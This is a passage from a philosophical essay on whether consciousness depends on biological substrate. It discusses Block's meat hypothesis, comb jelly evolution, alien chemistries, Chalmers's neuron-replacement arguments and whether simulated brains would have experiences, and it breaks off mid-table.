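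Computational functionalists tie consciousness to computational role alone. Block wants people to consider an alternative, the meat hypothesis, on which the realizer of that role matters as well. He calls the relevant mechanisms "subcomputational" because they lie beneath the computations and carry them out. He complains that several leading theories are neutral about meat without any argument for that neutrality. One is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

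As on Mindscape, he speculates that experience may depend on the brain's electrochemical signalling. Here he mentions changes in the mixture of ions in the fluid around neurons as a possible mechanism.

Block distinguishes his position, which is about mechanism, from Seth's, which he takes to be about material. An abacus and an electronic calculator add by different mechanisms, and Block thinks that kind of difference might matter to experience. He doesn't think it matters whether the abacus is made of iron or wood.

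In *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026) imagine a Chinese speaker whose neurotransmitters stop working. A tiny demon runs between the neurons instead, passing on electrical impulses exactly as the transmitters would have done, and the speaker behaves as before. Loginov and colleagues expect functionalists and biological naturalists to agree that the speaker still understands Chinese. But the demon has removed the chemical half of the electrochemical process, so someone who takes Block's suggestion seriously has no reason to be confident that the speaker still experiences anything.

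Block says we have to judge whether an unfamiliar being is conscious by extrapolating from ourselves, either from our computations or from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. Sophisticated AI systems are stronger candidates for consciousness if computation is what matters, and simple animals are if biology is. Block said on the Mindscape podcast that he had no reason to prefer one basis to the other and would give each a probability of 50%.

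### The comb jelly argument

Block also offers some evidence from evolution. Comb jellies are transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. According to Block, in at least one stage of their life their nervous system is entirely electrical, except where it connects to sensory cells and to the cells that move the animal. He thinks comb jellies may have been the first group to branch off from other animals. Their lineage didn't lead to more complex animals, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems gave rise to insects, octopuses and people. He takes this as a hint that electrochemical signalling made something possible that purely electrical signalling didn't, possibly including consciousness.

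The description of the nervous system needs some correction. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues published detailed electron microscope images of a young comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*. Neurons in its main nerve net were fused, with a single membrane running around many of them, rather than joined by electrical synapses. A fused network can conduct current from cell to cell without a chemical step, as Block's argument requires, but molecules can also drift through it. Neurons in the net also produce neuropeptides, which might carry signals outside the cells. The images show how the cells are arranged but not how they signal, so describing the net as "entirely electrical" is a guess.

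Biologists also disagree about where comb jellies belong on the animal tree. A 2023 study of chromosomes by Darrin Schultz and colleagues placed them as the first branch. Certain groups of genes sit on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in the single-celled relatives of animals, but have mixed together in sponges and all other animals. Such mixing is almost impossible to reverse, so comb jellies probably split off before it happened. But in 2025, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published an analysis of gene sequences that favoured sponges, which have no neurons, as the first branch. Block acknowledged on Mindscape that the question was unsettled, and guessed that biologists would still call comb jellies a dead end even if they weren't first.

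In a comment on the episode, a listener with a background in biology objected to the phrase "dead end", arguing that complexity isn't a goal of evolution and that a group that has survived for more than 500 million years has done very well. Block could narrow his claim to say only that no comb jelly evolved a complex brain. That seems true, but it is a single case, and comb jellies differ from other animals in many ways besides how their neurons connect.

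The larger problem is that the evidence fits functionalism just as well. Chemical synapses make it easier for one neuron to inhibit another and for connections to change with experience. A lineage with better inhibition and learning could evolve more complex behaviour whether or not chemistry contributed anything else. Block considers both abilities, but admits that electrical synapses can inhibit too. In some neurons, a spike is followed by a longer dip in voltage, and an electrical synapse may pass on more of the dip than of the spike. Learning is a better candidate for why chemistry matters, because in animal brains it depends heavily on chemical synapses. But if chemistry matters because it allows learning, it matters for its function, a possibility Block leaves open.

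The fact that every animal people seriously regard as conscious has an electrochemical nervous system also does little to show that experience depends on particular chemicals, because these animals all inherited that system from the same distant ancestor. They also inherited ribosomes, which build proteins in every cell, and nobody treats that as evidence that experience depends on ribosomes. To learn much from the pattern, we would need animals that had evolved complex brains without chemical synapses, and there don't seem to be any.

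### Is there a mechanism to find?

Critics of Block often ask what the crucial mechanism is. *Does consciousness require biology?* attributes this objection to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and agrees with it. The post credits Block with looking for a mechanism but argues that he hasn't found one. Changes in the ions around neurons are a candidate, but Block doesn't explain why they would produce experience when other physical changes don't. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner raises a related objection to Seth's version of the view, arguing that most of the biological properties Seth considers might not be unique to living things.

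Block answers that we need a breakthrough to explain why biology would matter, and that people are less likely to make one if they don't realize it is missing. This is a reasonable defence of research, but it isn't evidence that there is anything to discover. The blogger asks what problem the breakthrough would solve and how we would know when we had made it. Functionalists, however, haven't explained why any computation should produce experience either.

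Functionalism may seem simpler because it requires only the right organization, while the meat hypothesis may require both the right organization and the right mechanism. Block thinks this simplicity is an illusion if something non-biological can do what consciousness does in us. In that case, what consciousness does would be different from what it is, so a theory of one would not automatically be a theory of the other.

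The other objection is the blogger's point that every realizer also fills a lower-level role. An ion channel, for example, helps realize a neuron's firing, but it also has the role of opening at certain voltages and letting certain ions through, and something else might fill that role. So a functionalist can respond to any mechanism Block discovers by saying that the important role was at a lower level than people had thought. Block replies that if we keep going to lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't computation, unless the universe is fundamentally made of information.

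He is probably right about that, but his reply shows only that computation stops at some level, not that experience depends on anything below it. Block's own emphasis on mechanism also makes the objection harder to answer. If different ions would work, then what matters about the ions is how they behave, and a full description of that behavior looks very much like a description of a functional role.

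Block, like the bare functionalist, might insist that some behaviour is physical without being computational. The dispute would then be about how much detail to copy. An example from the Mindscape interview suggests that a system's mechanism is hard to separate from its behaviour. People who calculate by imagining an abacus make different mistakes from people who imagine written digits. The abacus group's errors tend to involve fives, because of how the beads work, while the digit group tends to go wrong when carrying. A coarse description would treat the two groups as equivalent because they do the same sums, but a finer one would not. If differences in mechanism usually leave such traces, a replacement that matched everything a brain does, including its errors and timing, would have to share much of the brain's mechanism.

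Block likes the idea of testing the hypothesis by training an AI system on text with no first-person point of view. If the system still expressed one, he would take that as some indication that a very different realizer could support experience. A sceptic could reply that the system had merely worked out how such a point of view would be useful. Even so, its words would be better evidence than the same words from a system that had learned them from people.

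Schwitzgebel has a more general worry about views like the meat hypothesis. Imagine two systems that learn, plan, cooperate and describe themselves equally well. If only one of them is conscious, then consciousness doesn't seem to play any important psychological role, which would be odd. This is less of a problem than it appears. Experience could be essential to these abilities in animals even if machines have them without it, just as petrol combustion is essential in most cars although electric cars run without it. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but thinks the burden of proof is on whoever asserts it.

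### Other chemistries

Since every known conscious animal uses much the same neurotransmitters, Pober and Schwitzgebel look beyond the Earth. They argue that consciousness is "substrate flexible", meaning that it can occur in physical materials substantially different from ours. Their argument has three premises:

1. The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
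3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

A behaviourally sophisticated species is defined here as one capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, with no mention of consciousness. The figure of a thousand comes from estimates of how common technological civilizations are. In one survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand civilizations would be only one for every billion galaxies. However, some astrobiologists think ours could be the only one.

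Pober and Schwitzgebel support the second premise with evidence from biochemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids, but there are about 10⁵⁴ possible sets made from the same few elements. A search of some of them found thousands that seemed to be as good as ours in important respects. Conditions on other planets might also favour other elements. In sulphuric acid, which forms the clouds of Venus, carbon could still provide the backbone of large molecules, while silicon served many of the functions that oxygen and nitrogen serve here. Life with a silicon backbone is much less likely, because silicon could form long chains only in conditions too cold for the other reactions such life would need. A complex organism would also need cells, or something like them, that could send signals quickly and adapt, but the two philosophers see no reason why only our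 chemistry could provide them.

Several neurotransmitters depend on which amino acids an organism uses. Glutamate is one of the 20 in our proteins, and our cells make serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline from others. Organisms with a different set of amino acids might have no serotonin at all. But scientists have found glutamate in meteorites, so it could occur in living things on many planets. Still, it would be surprising if every sophisticated species used it as a signal between cells.

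The third premise rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Just as astronomers assume by default that the Earth does not have a favoured position in the universe, we should assume that humans are not privileged, among behaviourally sophisticated species, in being conscious. If only 2% of those species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20% were conscious, we would be less lucky, and a thousand such species would include 200 conscious ones. Pober and Schwitzgebel think it very unlikely that all 200 would have our chemistry.

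The appeal to luck is weaker than it looks, because anyone who is conscious and wonders about this will find that their own species is conscious, whether 2% or 90% of sophisticated species are. Similarly, if only lottery winners could ask how common winning is, we would learn very little from the fact that someone was asking. Pober and Schwitzgebel also argue, without appealing to luck, that if some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, there should be a corresponding important difference in function. They see no reason to expect every species with a different chemistry to have a functional deficit. This is plausible, but it assumes that consciousness depends on function rather than on the mechanism that performs it. Someone who gives the meat hypothesis even odds won't accept that assumption without further argument.

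If the argument works anyway, it would support C1, the conclusion that experience isn't tied to our particular chemicals, without relying on P3 or on exact copies of human brains in other materials. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Block and others that such copies are probably impossible, and they allow that humanlike consciousness may need something very like human biology. They conclude that other kinds of consciousness could exist without it.

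Even if creatures with very different chemistries from ours could be conscious, it doesn't follow that computer chips could be. A creature with strange proteins in a sea of acid would still be alive, and it might signal with a mixture of chemicals and electricity, as we do. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and sees no such reason yet for today's chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have accepted a variety of alien chemistries, anyone who excludes silicon chips needs to explain why.

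## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known positive argument for P3 is a thought experiment. Engineers replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and each chip does exactly what the old neuron did. The person behaves as before. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argues that her experience would very probably stay the same, even when no neurons were left.

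### Organizational invariance

The conclusion that Chalmers wants to establish is the principle of organizational invariance. It holds that if a system has experiences, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organization has experiences of exactly the same kind. A description of a system's functional organization specifies three things:

1. how many parts the system has
2. which states each part can be in
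3. how the state of each part depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on inputs from outside, and how the system's outputs depend on those states

The description leaves out what the parts are made of. It is "fine-grained" if it is detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain is probably detailed enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping duplicate of you wouldn't share your waking experiences.

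The principle amounts to P3 with "the same processing" defined at this level of detail. It concerns what can happen under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers accepts that we can imagine a silicon copy of a person that feels nothing, but he doesn't think we can infer from this whether such a copy could exist.

### Fading qualia

Suppose that someone is at a basketball game. She sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd roar and has a throbbing headache. Suppose also that a robot with a silicon brain has the same functional organization and is in the same situation. The argument then runs as follows:

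1. Assume that the robot has no experience, because silicon is the wrong material.
2. A series of intermediate cases connects the person to the robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all have the same organization.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades gradually.
4. A sudden disappearance is very implausible.
5. If experience fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but judges that they are vivid, although he is rational and paying attention.
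6. It is very implausible that there could be such a person.
7. So the assumption is probably false, and the robot has experiences like the person's.

Chalmers defends the fourth step by pointing out that, if it were false, replacing one neuron would have to switch off a whole field of vivid experience. Engineers could even replace the neuron a few molecules at a time, and then replacing a few molecules would have to switch off the experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

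Joe, the person in the fifth step, might see pale pink where the original person sees bright red. He might hear the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feel only a twinge where she has a headache. But he exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise just as she does, because his brain has the same organization as hers. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities and judgments change at the same time. Joe, however, can still tell apart every shade of red that she can.

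The argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chalmers replies that he doesn't assume small changes never add up. He allows that the change could be gradual, but objects to what the intermediate stages would be like.

### What "the same judgments" assumes

The claim that Joe's judgments stay the same assumes that a judgment is a functional state, which any system with the right organization will be in. Searle instead imagined a patient who, as the chips go in, finds that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice saying that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could correspond to the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when he was calmly watching the game, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips are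 having the new thoughts.

This is a good reply to Searle, but a judgment about an experience may partly consist of the experience itself. If so, nobody can fully think "this is bright red" without experiencing bright red, and Joe would use the same words without making the same judgment.

Chalmers also assumes that rational, undistracted conscious beings are generally right about their own experiences. He treats this as something learned from observation, but all the observations come from beings with ordinary brains. A fuel gauge is reliable because a float in the tank moves with the fuel. If a mechanic replaced the float with a device that sent the signal for a full tank, the gauge would read "full" even if the tank were empty. The engineers likewise choose chips that will keep Joe's reports the same, whatever happens to his experience.

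A functionalist can object that the comparison assumes experience is separate from the brain's processing, as fuel is separate from the signals that measure it, when that is the point in dispute. If experience were separate in this way, it would also be puzzling why our judgments about it are usually right.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the robot has experiences, they might differ from the person's. It might see blue where she sees red. The fading argument doesn't rule this out, because someone in the middle of the series could have vivid experiences of an intermediate colour and be right that they were vivid.

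Chalmers therefore adds a second argument. He divides the series into ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must involve a change that a person would notice if she experienced both sides of it. He then imagines installing the silicon circuit for that stage in her head as a backup, with a switch that transfers control between it and the matching neurons. If the material matters, the colour she experiences when she looks at an apple will change each time the switch is flipped. But she will notice nothing, even if she is staring at the apple, because the two circuits do the same job.

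The argument can't rule out differences too small to notice. Chalmers considered it stronger than the fading argument in 1995 but now ranks the fading argument higher, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

Chalmers also suggests that if material details mattered, our own experiences might be "dancing" all the time, since the molecules in our neurons constantly move and change. A biological naturalist can answer that replacing a worn-out protein with a new copy is nothing like replacing a cell with a chip. This reply is reasonable, but it requires an account of which physical changes matter, and Block admits that he doesn't yet have one.

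### Removing the molecules

Chalmers imagines that the first chip has tiny converters that turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and turn the chip's results back into electricity and chemicals. When chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the engineers replace the converters between them with an ordinary digital connection. This step is crucial for the argument about chemicals because it removes the neurotransmitter.

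The step preserves the brain's organization only if the connection does everything the molecules did. One chip could send the other a number in place of glutamate, and the second chip could respond as the old receptors would have. But glutamate also affects nearby astrocytes, a type of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, cites evidence that astrocytes also release glutamate and directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. Glia also release TNF, the protein in the fibroblast experiments, which helps neurons keep their activity within a normal range.

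Chalmers says that if glia matter, the engineers will replace them too. Until then, the chips must keep releasing and detecting real molecules to exchange signals with the living cells around them.

| Signal | What else responds to it | When the engineers can stop using the real molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Glutamate at a synapse | Nearby astrocytes and neurons | When all the cells that respond to it are artificial |
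| Dopamine | Cells up to several micrometres away, and blood vessels | When everything in range that responds to it is artificial |
| Nitric oxide | Cells in every direction, and blood vessels | When everything in range that responds to it is artificial |
| Cortisol from the adrenal glands | Cells throughout the body | Not while the body is alive, so the artificial brain must detect it |
| Oxytocin released into the blood | The uterus and other organs | Not while the body is alive, so the artificial brain must release it |

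Active neurons also increase the blood flow around them, partly by releasing nitric oxide. The living neurons around a chip would still need the oxygen this blood carries. If the chip didn't signal to the blood vessels, those neurons might work less well, and the organization would change.

By the end of the series, no neurotransmitters pass between the parts of the brain, but hormones still pass between the brain and the body. If the argument works, it shows that someone could feel afraid with no noradrenaline in her brain. To show the same for the adrenaline in her blood, the engineers would have to replace the heart and other organs as well.

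The engineers could also leave every neuron alive and change only the connections. The demon that Loginov and colleagues imagined does this, and the experiments with light did it crudely for a few cells. Suppose the engineers replaced a frightened woman's noradrenaline signals one by one with digital signals that had the same effects at the same times. If fear depends on the molecule itself, her fear would fade to slight unease or vanish, though her heart would still pound and she would still say she was terrified. This version addresses the question about chemicals most directly and also challenges Block's suggestion that experience depends on the interaction of electrical and chemical signals.

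### Could anything but a neuron do a neuron's job?

Existing artificial neurons do only a few of the things that real neurons do. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, mentions a chip from 1991 that responded to an electric current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* describes later chips that recreate the ion channels of particular rat neurons. Their makers were still developing silicon synapses to connect them. Brinz also describes a device from 2020 that researchers joined to living cells that release dopamine. The dopamine changed the strength of the connection, much as it can at a real synapse.

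Cao doubts that engineers could ever match the full list. The more functions a part has to perform, the fewer materials can perform them all, and a neuron has many. Its outputs include changes inside the cell, since those affect how it will respond later. Some of its molecules also have more than one function. ATP supplies cells with energy but also carries signals between them, so engineers couldn't treat an artificial neuron's energy supply as separate from its signalling. Brinz quotes Chirimuuta as saying that a perfect equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate".

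In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith objects to the idea of an exact functional copy in another material because he thinks a silicon brain would do different things. A robot and a person can both learn and perceive in a broad sense, but they differ in details, some of which matter for how minds work. For example, living neurons change slightly whenever they are used, while engineers design computers not to. Replacing a person's neurons with chips would therefore change her behaviour as well as her brain, if only in its timing or in how exactly she repeated a movement. We would then not have to conclude that she still had a human kind of experience.

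Parra (2025) makes the most sweeping version of this objection in a forum essay, *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*. Parra points out that neurons affect one another through electric fields as well as synapses, and argues that speed is part of function. A self-driving car that took seconds to recognise a pedestrian would not be equivalent to one that took milliseconds. The chips can't run slowly, because they have to keep up with living neurons and a living body.

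Parra adds that quantum mechanics underlies everything in the brain, and cites evidence that some isotopes of xenon are much weaker anaesthetics than others, although they are chemically almost identical. Mitchell Porter has some sympathy with quantum theories of consciousness, but replies in a comment on the essay that such processes don't challenge the computational theory of mind. They only mean that an artificial neuron has to be more detailed. Parra answers that the extra detail may be enormous.

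Porter is right that if xenon isotopes affect the brain differently, an artificial neuron has one more effect to reproduce. Parra's comparison with a laser beam, whose full causal behaviour only another laser beam can reproduce, also sets a stricter standard than the thought experiment needs. A chip has to reproduce only the effects that make a difference to the rest of the brain, so it doesn't have to weigh the same as a neuron or burn at the same temperature. Cao's objection is harder to answer because the effects she lists do make a difference to the rest of the brain.

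None of this refutes the principle of organizational invariance, which concerns only systems with the same organization. Chalmers says that if silicon can't have the same organization as a brain, silicon brains are irrelevant to the principle. Cao agrees that her discussion of replacing neurons is compatible with the principle. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar contrasts Cao with Block. For Block, biology may contribute something to experience besides its function, whereas for Cao we need biology because nothing else can perform the function.

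Cao is therefore objecting to P4 and P5, not P3. But if only something very like a neuron can do a neuron's job, Chalmers's principle might be true and still never apply to anything without neurotransmitters. C1 would then lose its support even though P3 was true.

### Could experience fade without anyone noticing?

Block's objection would apply even if the chips were perfect. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, quotes him listing features of the brain that may be hard to copy, such as the slow spread of neurotransmitters through the fluid between cells. Block then grants that the replacement is possible despite these difficulties. He objects that inferring unchanged experience from unchanged behaviour begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether experience would change.

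Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers says that these people aren't reasoning normally, whereas Joe's mind works as well as anyone's. Mogensen reports Block's reply that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which looks like a malfunction. Saying that Joe must be healthy because his functional organization is normal assumes that only functional organization matters.

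I think Block is right that a determined opponent can still reject the argument's conclusion. But the opponent must then accept that someone could pass every psychological test and still be sincerely wrong about their own experience. That counts against the opponent's position, though less so for people who already think that experience often occurs without access.

Mogensen tries to avoid the problem by denying that Joe has faint experiences. Suppose that sculptors gradually replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze statue, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, if the experience of the game is a pattern of activity in living brain tissue, it may become unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. It would then be unclear whether Joe was having the original vivid experience,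 but clear that he wasn't having a different, fainter one. So no one who is definitely conscious would be wrong about what his experience is like.

Someone who thinks that experience requires electrochemical signalling can give the same reply. Some of the brain's synapses are already electrical, and there is probably no exact number that must be chemical.

But if the engineers began with all the neurons that handle vision, Joe might definitely hear the crowd and definitely see nothing, while insisting that he could see. The original problem would then return. To rule this out, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. If holism is true, Joe's hearing couldn't be definitely conscious while his vision was definitely gone. Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it, with some reservations. Mogensen adds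 that a leading reason to reject it is evidence that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If that activity is enough, people may often have experiences that they can't report, which weakens Chalmers's assumption that we are usually right about our experiences.

Others defend a sudden disappearance. Mogensen discusses a model by Sebastián and Martínez in which H is how vivid an experience is and L rises and falls with the number of active neurons:

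rate of change of H = LH + H³ − H⁵

When L is 0, H can stay steady at 1. As L falls to −0.25, the steady value of H falls to about 0.71. When L is just below −0.25, the only steady value of H is 0, so losing very few neurons could extinguish a fairly vivid experience. This shows that gradual causes can have abrupt effects. But Mogensen points out that there is no positive reason to think that experience obeys such an equation, and H still passes through every value on its way to 0. Experience in the model also fades from 1 to 0.71 before the collapse, and the person would presumably fail to notice this.

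The argument may also prove too much. Pelczar uses a version of the dancing qualia argument to defend the view that an artificial brain with the same inputs and outputs as yours would have the same experiences, however it processed those inputs. On such views, even a computer that looked up every response in a vast set of spreadsheets could have a mind. If that is right, experience doesn't depend on the brain's inner processing, and P3 requires more than is necessary for experience. Chalmers can reply that his chips preserve the organization on which judgments depend, while a spreadsheet might produce the same words without the same judgments. That reply is fair, but it means the subject's words alone can't show that nothing has changed.

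### If the replacement is only approximate

Real chips would differ at least slightly from the neurons they replaced. Chalmers has argued that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for reproducing our mental abilities, because a chip need only stay within a noisy neuron's normal range. Godfrey-Smith answers that small differences can build up over time.

Suppose that a neuron takes 5 milliseconds on average to respond to a signal, with random variation of about 1 millisecond, and that a chip takes 5.1 milliseconds on average. No one could tell which was which from a single response. But in a chain of 1,000 responses, each triggered by the last, the random variations largely cancel out, leaving about 32 milliseconds, while the chip's extra delays add up to 100 milliseconds. The chip therefore has to match the neuron's average as well as stay within its range. It also has to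 change with use as the neuron would have. These requirements are demanding, but the chip doesn't have to copy every random fluctuation to meet them.

If the person's judgments changed a little, Chalmers could no longer say that nothing functional had changed, but he could still say that it would be odd for a large change in experience to produce only a small change in judgment. Godfrey-Smith would answer that the change inside the brain might be large even if its effects on behaviour were small. An approximate replacement therefore gives some reason to expect similar but not identical experiences, and only to someone who already thinks that experience and judgment usually go together.

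An actual operation would be hard to interpret. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's visual cortex and colours began to look dull to her, a functionalist could say that the chips had left out some of the processing. If she said that everything looked normal, the chips would have reproduced enough of the processing for her to see and describe colours, which would support P4 for that part of the brain. Her report would be much weaker evidence about P3, since someone who believes in unnoticed fading would expect her to say the same thing. The operation could be more useful for finding out which details matter to her judgments. If the surgeons switched off the chips' release of nitric oxide and she had trouble learning new faces but described colours as before, they would know that her colour judgments, at least, didn't depend on it.

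## Whether a simulated brain would have experiences

Suppose that the engineers give up on surgery and write a program instead. They scan the brain of the woman in Dennett's example as a yellow car goes past, and their program reproduces everything in it that affects her behaviour, including the noradrenaline. When they run it on a computer across the room, simulated neurons fire, the number that stands for the noradrenaline level goes up, and the words "I'm scared" appear on the screen. (A language model that printed the same words would not be a brain simulation, because its parts don't correspond to the parts of any brain.)

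The first half of P5 would then be true, whatever the project had cost. The second half is the claim that the computer is doing the brain's processing and not merely describing it. The silicon chips in Chalmers's thought experiment had to act on the living cells around them, so they couldn't have been mere descriptions. A computer across the room doesn't act on any cells, so it is less obvious that anything in it is doing what the woman's brain did.

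### Storms and sums

Searle raised the best-known objection in 1980. He argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He thought the same was true of simulated love and pain.

Searle also considered a program that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He compared it to a set of water pipes with a connection for each synapse, worked by a man who follows English instructions about which valves to turn. The pipes give the right answers in Chinese, but Searle thought that neither the man, the pipes, nor the two together understood Chinese. In his view, they had the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to cause mental states. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, stress that Searle accepted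 that machines could think, since he counted the brain as a machine, and objected only to the idea that running a program is enough.

The pipes argument is less persuasive than the storm argument, because someone who watched a real brain one synapse at a time wouldn't see any understanding either. The usual reply to the storm argument is that a program simulating a person adding 17 and 25 really does add them and get 42. Seth accepts that the same is true of much of intelligence. Computers really do play chess, or at least a version of it, because playing chess is a matter of what a system does.

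*No digital consciousness*, a 2016 post on the blog Conscious Entities, points out that a simulation copies some properties of a thing and leaves out others. A computer simulating the blogger doing arithmetic gets the right result if it does the calculation, but not if it animates a figure chalking random characters on a board, though the animation might be better for a play. A rain simulation that turned on sprinklers during a performance would make people wet. So calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is also the real thing. That depends on which properties make the thing what it is, and whether the computer has them.

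A simulated storm produces no rain because rain has to be made of water, but a simulated calculation can produce a real sum because a sum only has to have the right relation to the numbers added. Seth concludes that simulating something is guaranteed to produce an instance of it only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computational functionalists claim that computation is sufficient for experience. People who treat the storm as a refutation of that claim, or the sum as a proof of it, are assuming what they need to show.

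In a discussion with the physicist Carroll, who hosts the Mindscape podcast, Block started with the examples of rainstorms and gravity. Carroll objected that a person inside an accurate simulation of a storm would say she was getting wet. Block replied that he shouldn't have used the word "simulation". He wanted to know whether a machine that implements the computations in a mental process must also have that process's mental properties. He thinks there is a good case that it must for reasoning, since a machine that carries out those computations is arguably reasoning. But consciousness might be more like freezing, which Block used as a more careful example. When water freezes, its molecules lock into a crystal, and a computer can carry out all the calculations involved without anything in it freezing. Block said we don't know whether consciousness is like this.

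The person in the simulated storm doesn't help the functionalist much because, as Seth notes, supposing that she feels wet assumes that computation is enough for experience. But the example does show that experience differs from rain, since we can see that the computer is dry but can't see whether a computer, or a brain, has experiences. The comparison with a storm therefore can't replace an account of what experience requires.

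### When a machine implements a computation

Whether the computer is doing the brain's processing also depends on what it takes to implement a computation. If people could match any physical system to any program by choosing suitable labels, as Searle did with his wall and WordStar, then implementation would be far too easy to explain anything. Chalmers gave an influential answer in the 1990s. On his account, a physical system implements a computation if it meets three conditions:

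1. The system has a separate part for each variable in the computation.
2. Different states of each part correspond to different values of its variable.
3. The states of the parts cause one another to change as the computation's rules require.

The third condition covers every combination of states that the parts could be in, including those that never occur, which is why the warming rock doesn't meet it. Suppose a neuron raises an alarm only if it receives a signal about a yellow car and the noradrenaline level is high. A program could represent this as "alarm = signal AND high". The rule covers four combinations, and the alarm must go on in one and stay off in the other three. With 100 variables of this kind, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and a working computer would respond correctly to any of them.

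Chalmers's account also explains why storms and sums differ. A storm requires water and wind as well as the right pattern of causes, while a sum requires only the pattern. Chalmers thinks experience also requires only the right pattern, for the reasons he gave in the neuron-replacement argument. So he expects a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain to have experiences if its circuits affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did.

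One objection concerns the combinations that never occur. Suppose the engineers run the program once, note which circuits it didn't use, and disable them. If they run it again with the same inputs, exactly the same physical events occur in the working circuits. But the machine no longer implements the computation, because it would go wrong with different inputs. It seems strange that disabling unused circuits could remove an experience. Campero and colleagues include this among 14 objections to digital consciousness, describing computation as "counterfactually loaded" in a way that consciousness isn't.

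A functionalist can reply that brains raise the same puzzle. If surgeons disabled all the neurons that weren't firing while a person looked at a red apple, and the active neurons fired exactly as before, it isn't obvious that the apple would look the same to her. Our intuitions about such cases are weak because nobody has ever been in one.

### Simulated glutamate and real circuits

If a program simulates a neurotransmitter, does anything in the computer play the transmitter's part? To represent the 900 or so glutamate molecules in a synaptic gap, a very detailed program would store a position for each one, while a simpler program would store only the number 900, which is 1110000100 in binary. In ordinary computer memory, each 1 or 0 is the presence or absence of electric charge on a tiny capacitor. To calculate how many receptors open, the processor reads these charges and then changes the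 charges that represent the receptors.

These are real events, and the charges that represent the glutamate affect what happens. If the stored number had been 0, the charges that represent the receptors would not have changed. So the simulated glutamate isn't just a label in the programmer's mind.

A real glutamate molecule touches the receptor it opens, but in a simulation the charges that represent glutamate never touch the charges that represent the receptor. The same processor carries out this interaction and billions of others. This probably doesn't matter for Chalmers's account, since one state can cause another through an intermediary, as when a thermostat turns on a boiler through a wire and a relay.

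The choice of program matters more. The simpler program has no separate part for each molecule, so it could implement a computation on glutamate levels but not one on individual molecules. Programs can also take shortcuts. In the earlier example of receptors exposed to a steady level of transmitter, one program might update the bound fraction ten times to reach its value after a millisecond, while another might use the exact solution to calculate that value in one step. The first program goes through a series of states, each causing the next, as the receptors do, and the second skips the intermediate states. If experience depends on those states, two programs could produce almost the same results for a brain even though only one of them carried out the brain's processing.

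A simulation's outputs are not enough to establish the second half of P5, even for a computational functionalist. A program designed to predict a brain with as little computation as possible might leave out the structure that Chalmers thinks matters.

### Do the parts need integrity?

Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, argues that even the right pattern of causes may not be enough for experience. He treats a system's functional organization as a long list of claims, such as "if part A is in state X and part B is in state Y, then part A will go into state U". To check whether a system fits the list, we have to divide it into parts, which he calls carving. If every way of carving a system is acceptable, some very odd systems have the same organization as a human brain.

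One of his examples is a wall of frozen human brains, with at least one for every state that a brain can be in. A computer moves an arrow from brain to brain, always to the one whose state should come next. The brains it points to follow the same sequence of states as a living brain, although every brain on the wall is inert. In another example, an enormous number encodes the state of a brain, and a computer looks up the next number in a table. Neither system could exist, because the wall or table would be far too big for the visible universe, but few people would expect either one to have experiences.

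Shiller concludes that the parts need "integrity", meaning that the physical states that make up a part should belong together for some reason besides the role we assign to it. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts already excludes the enormous number, since a single number has to represent every neuron. To exclude the wall of brains, we might also require that the material making up one part not depend on the states of the others.

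Ordinary computers are much less strange than the wall, but Shiller identifies several ways in which their parts have less integrity than neurons do.

| Feature | In a brain | In a conventional computer |
|---|---|---|
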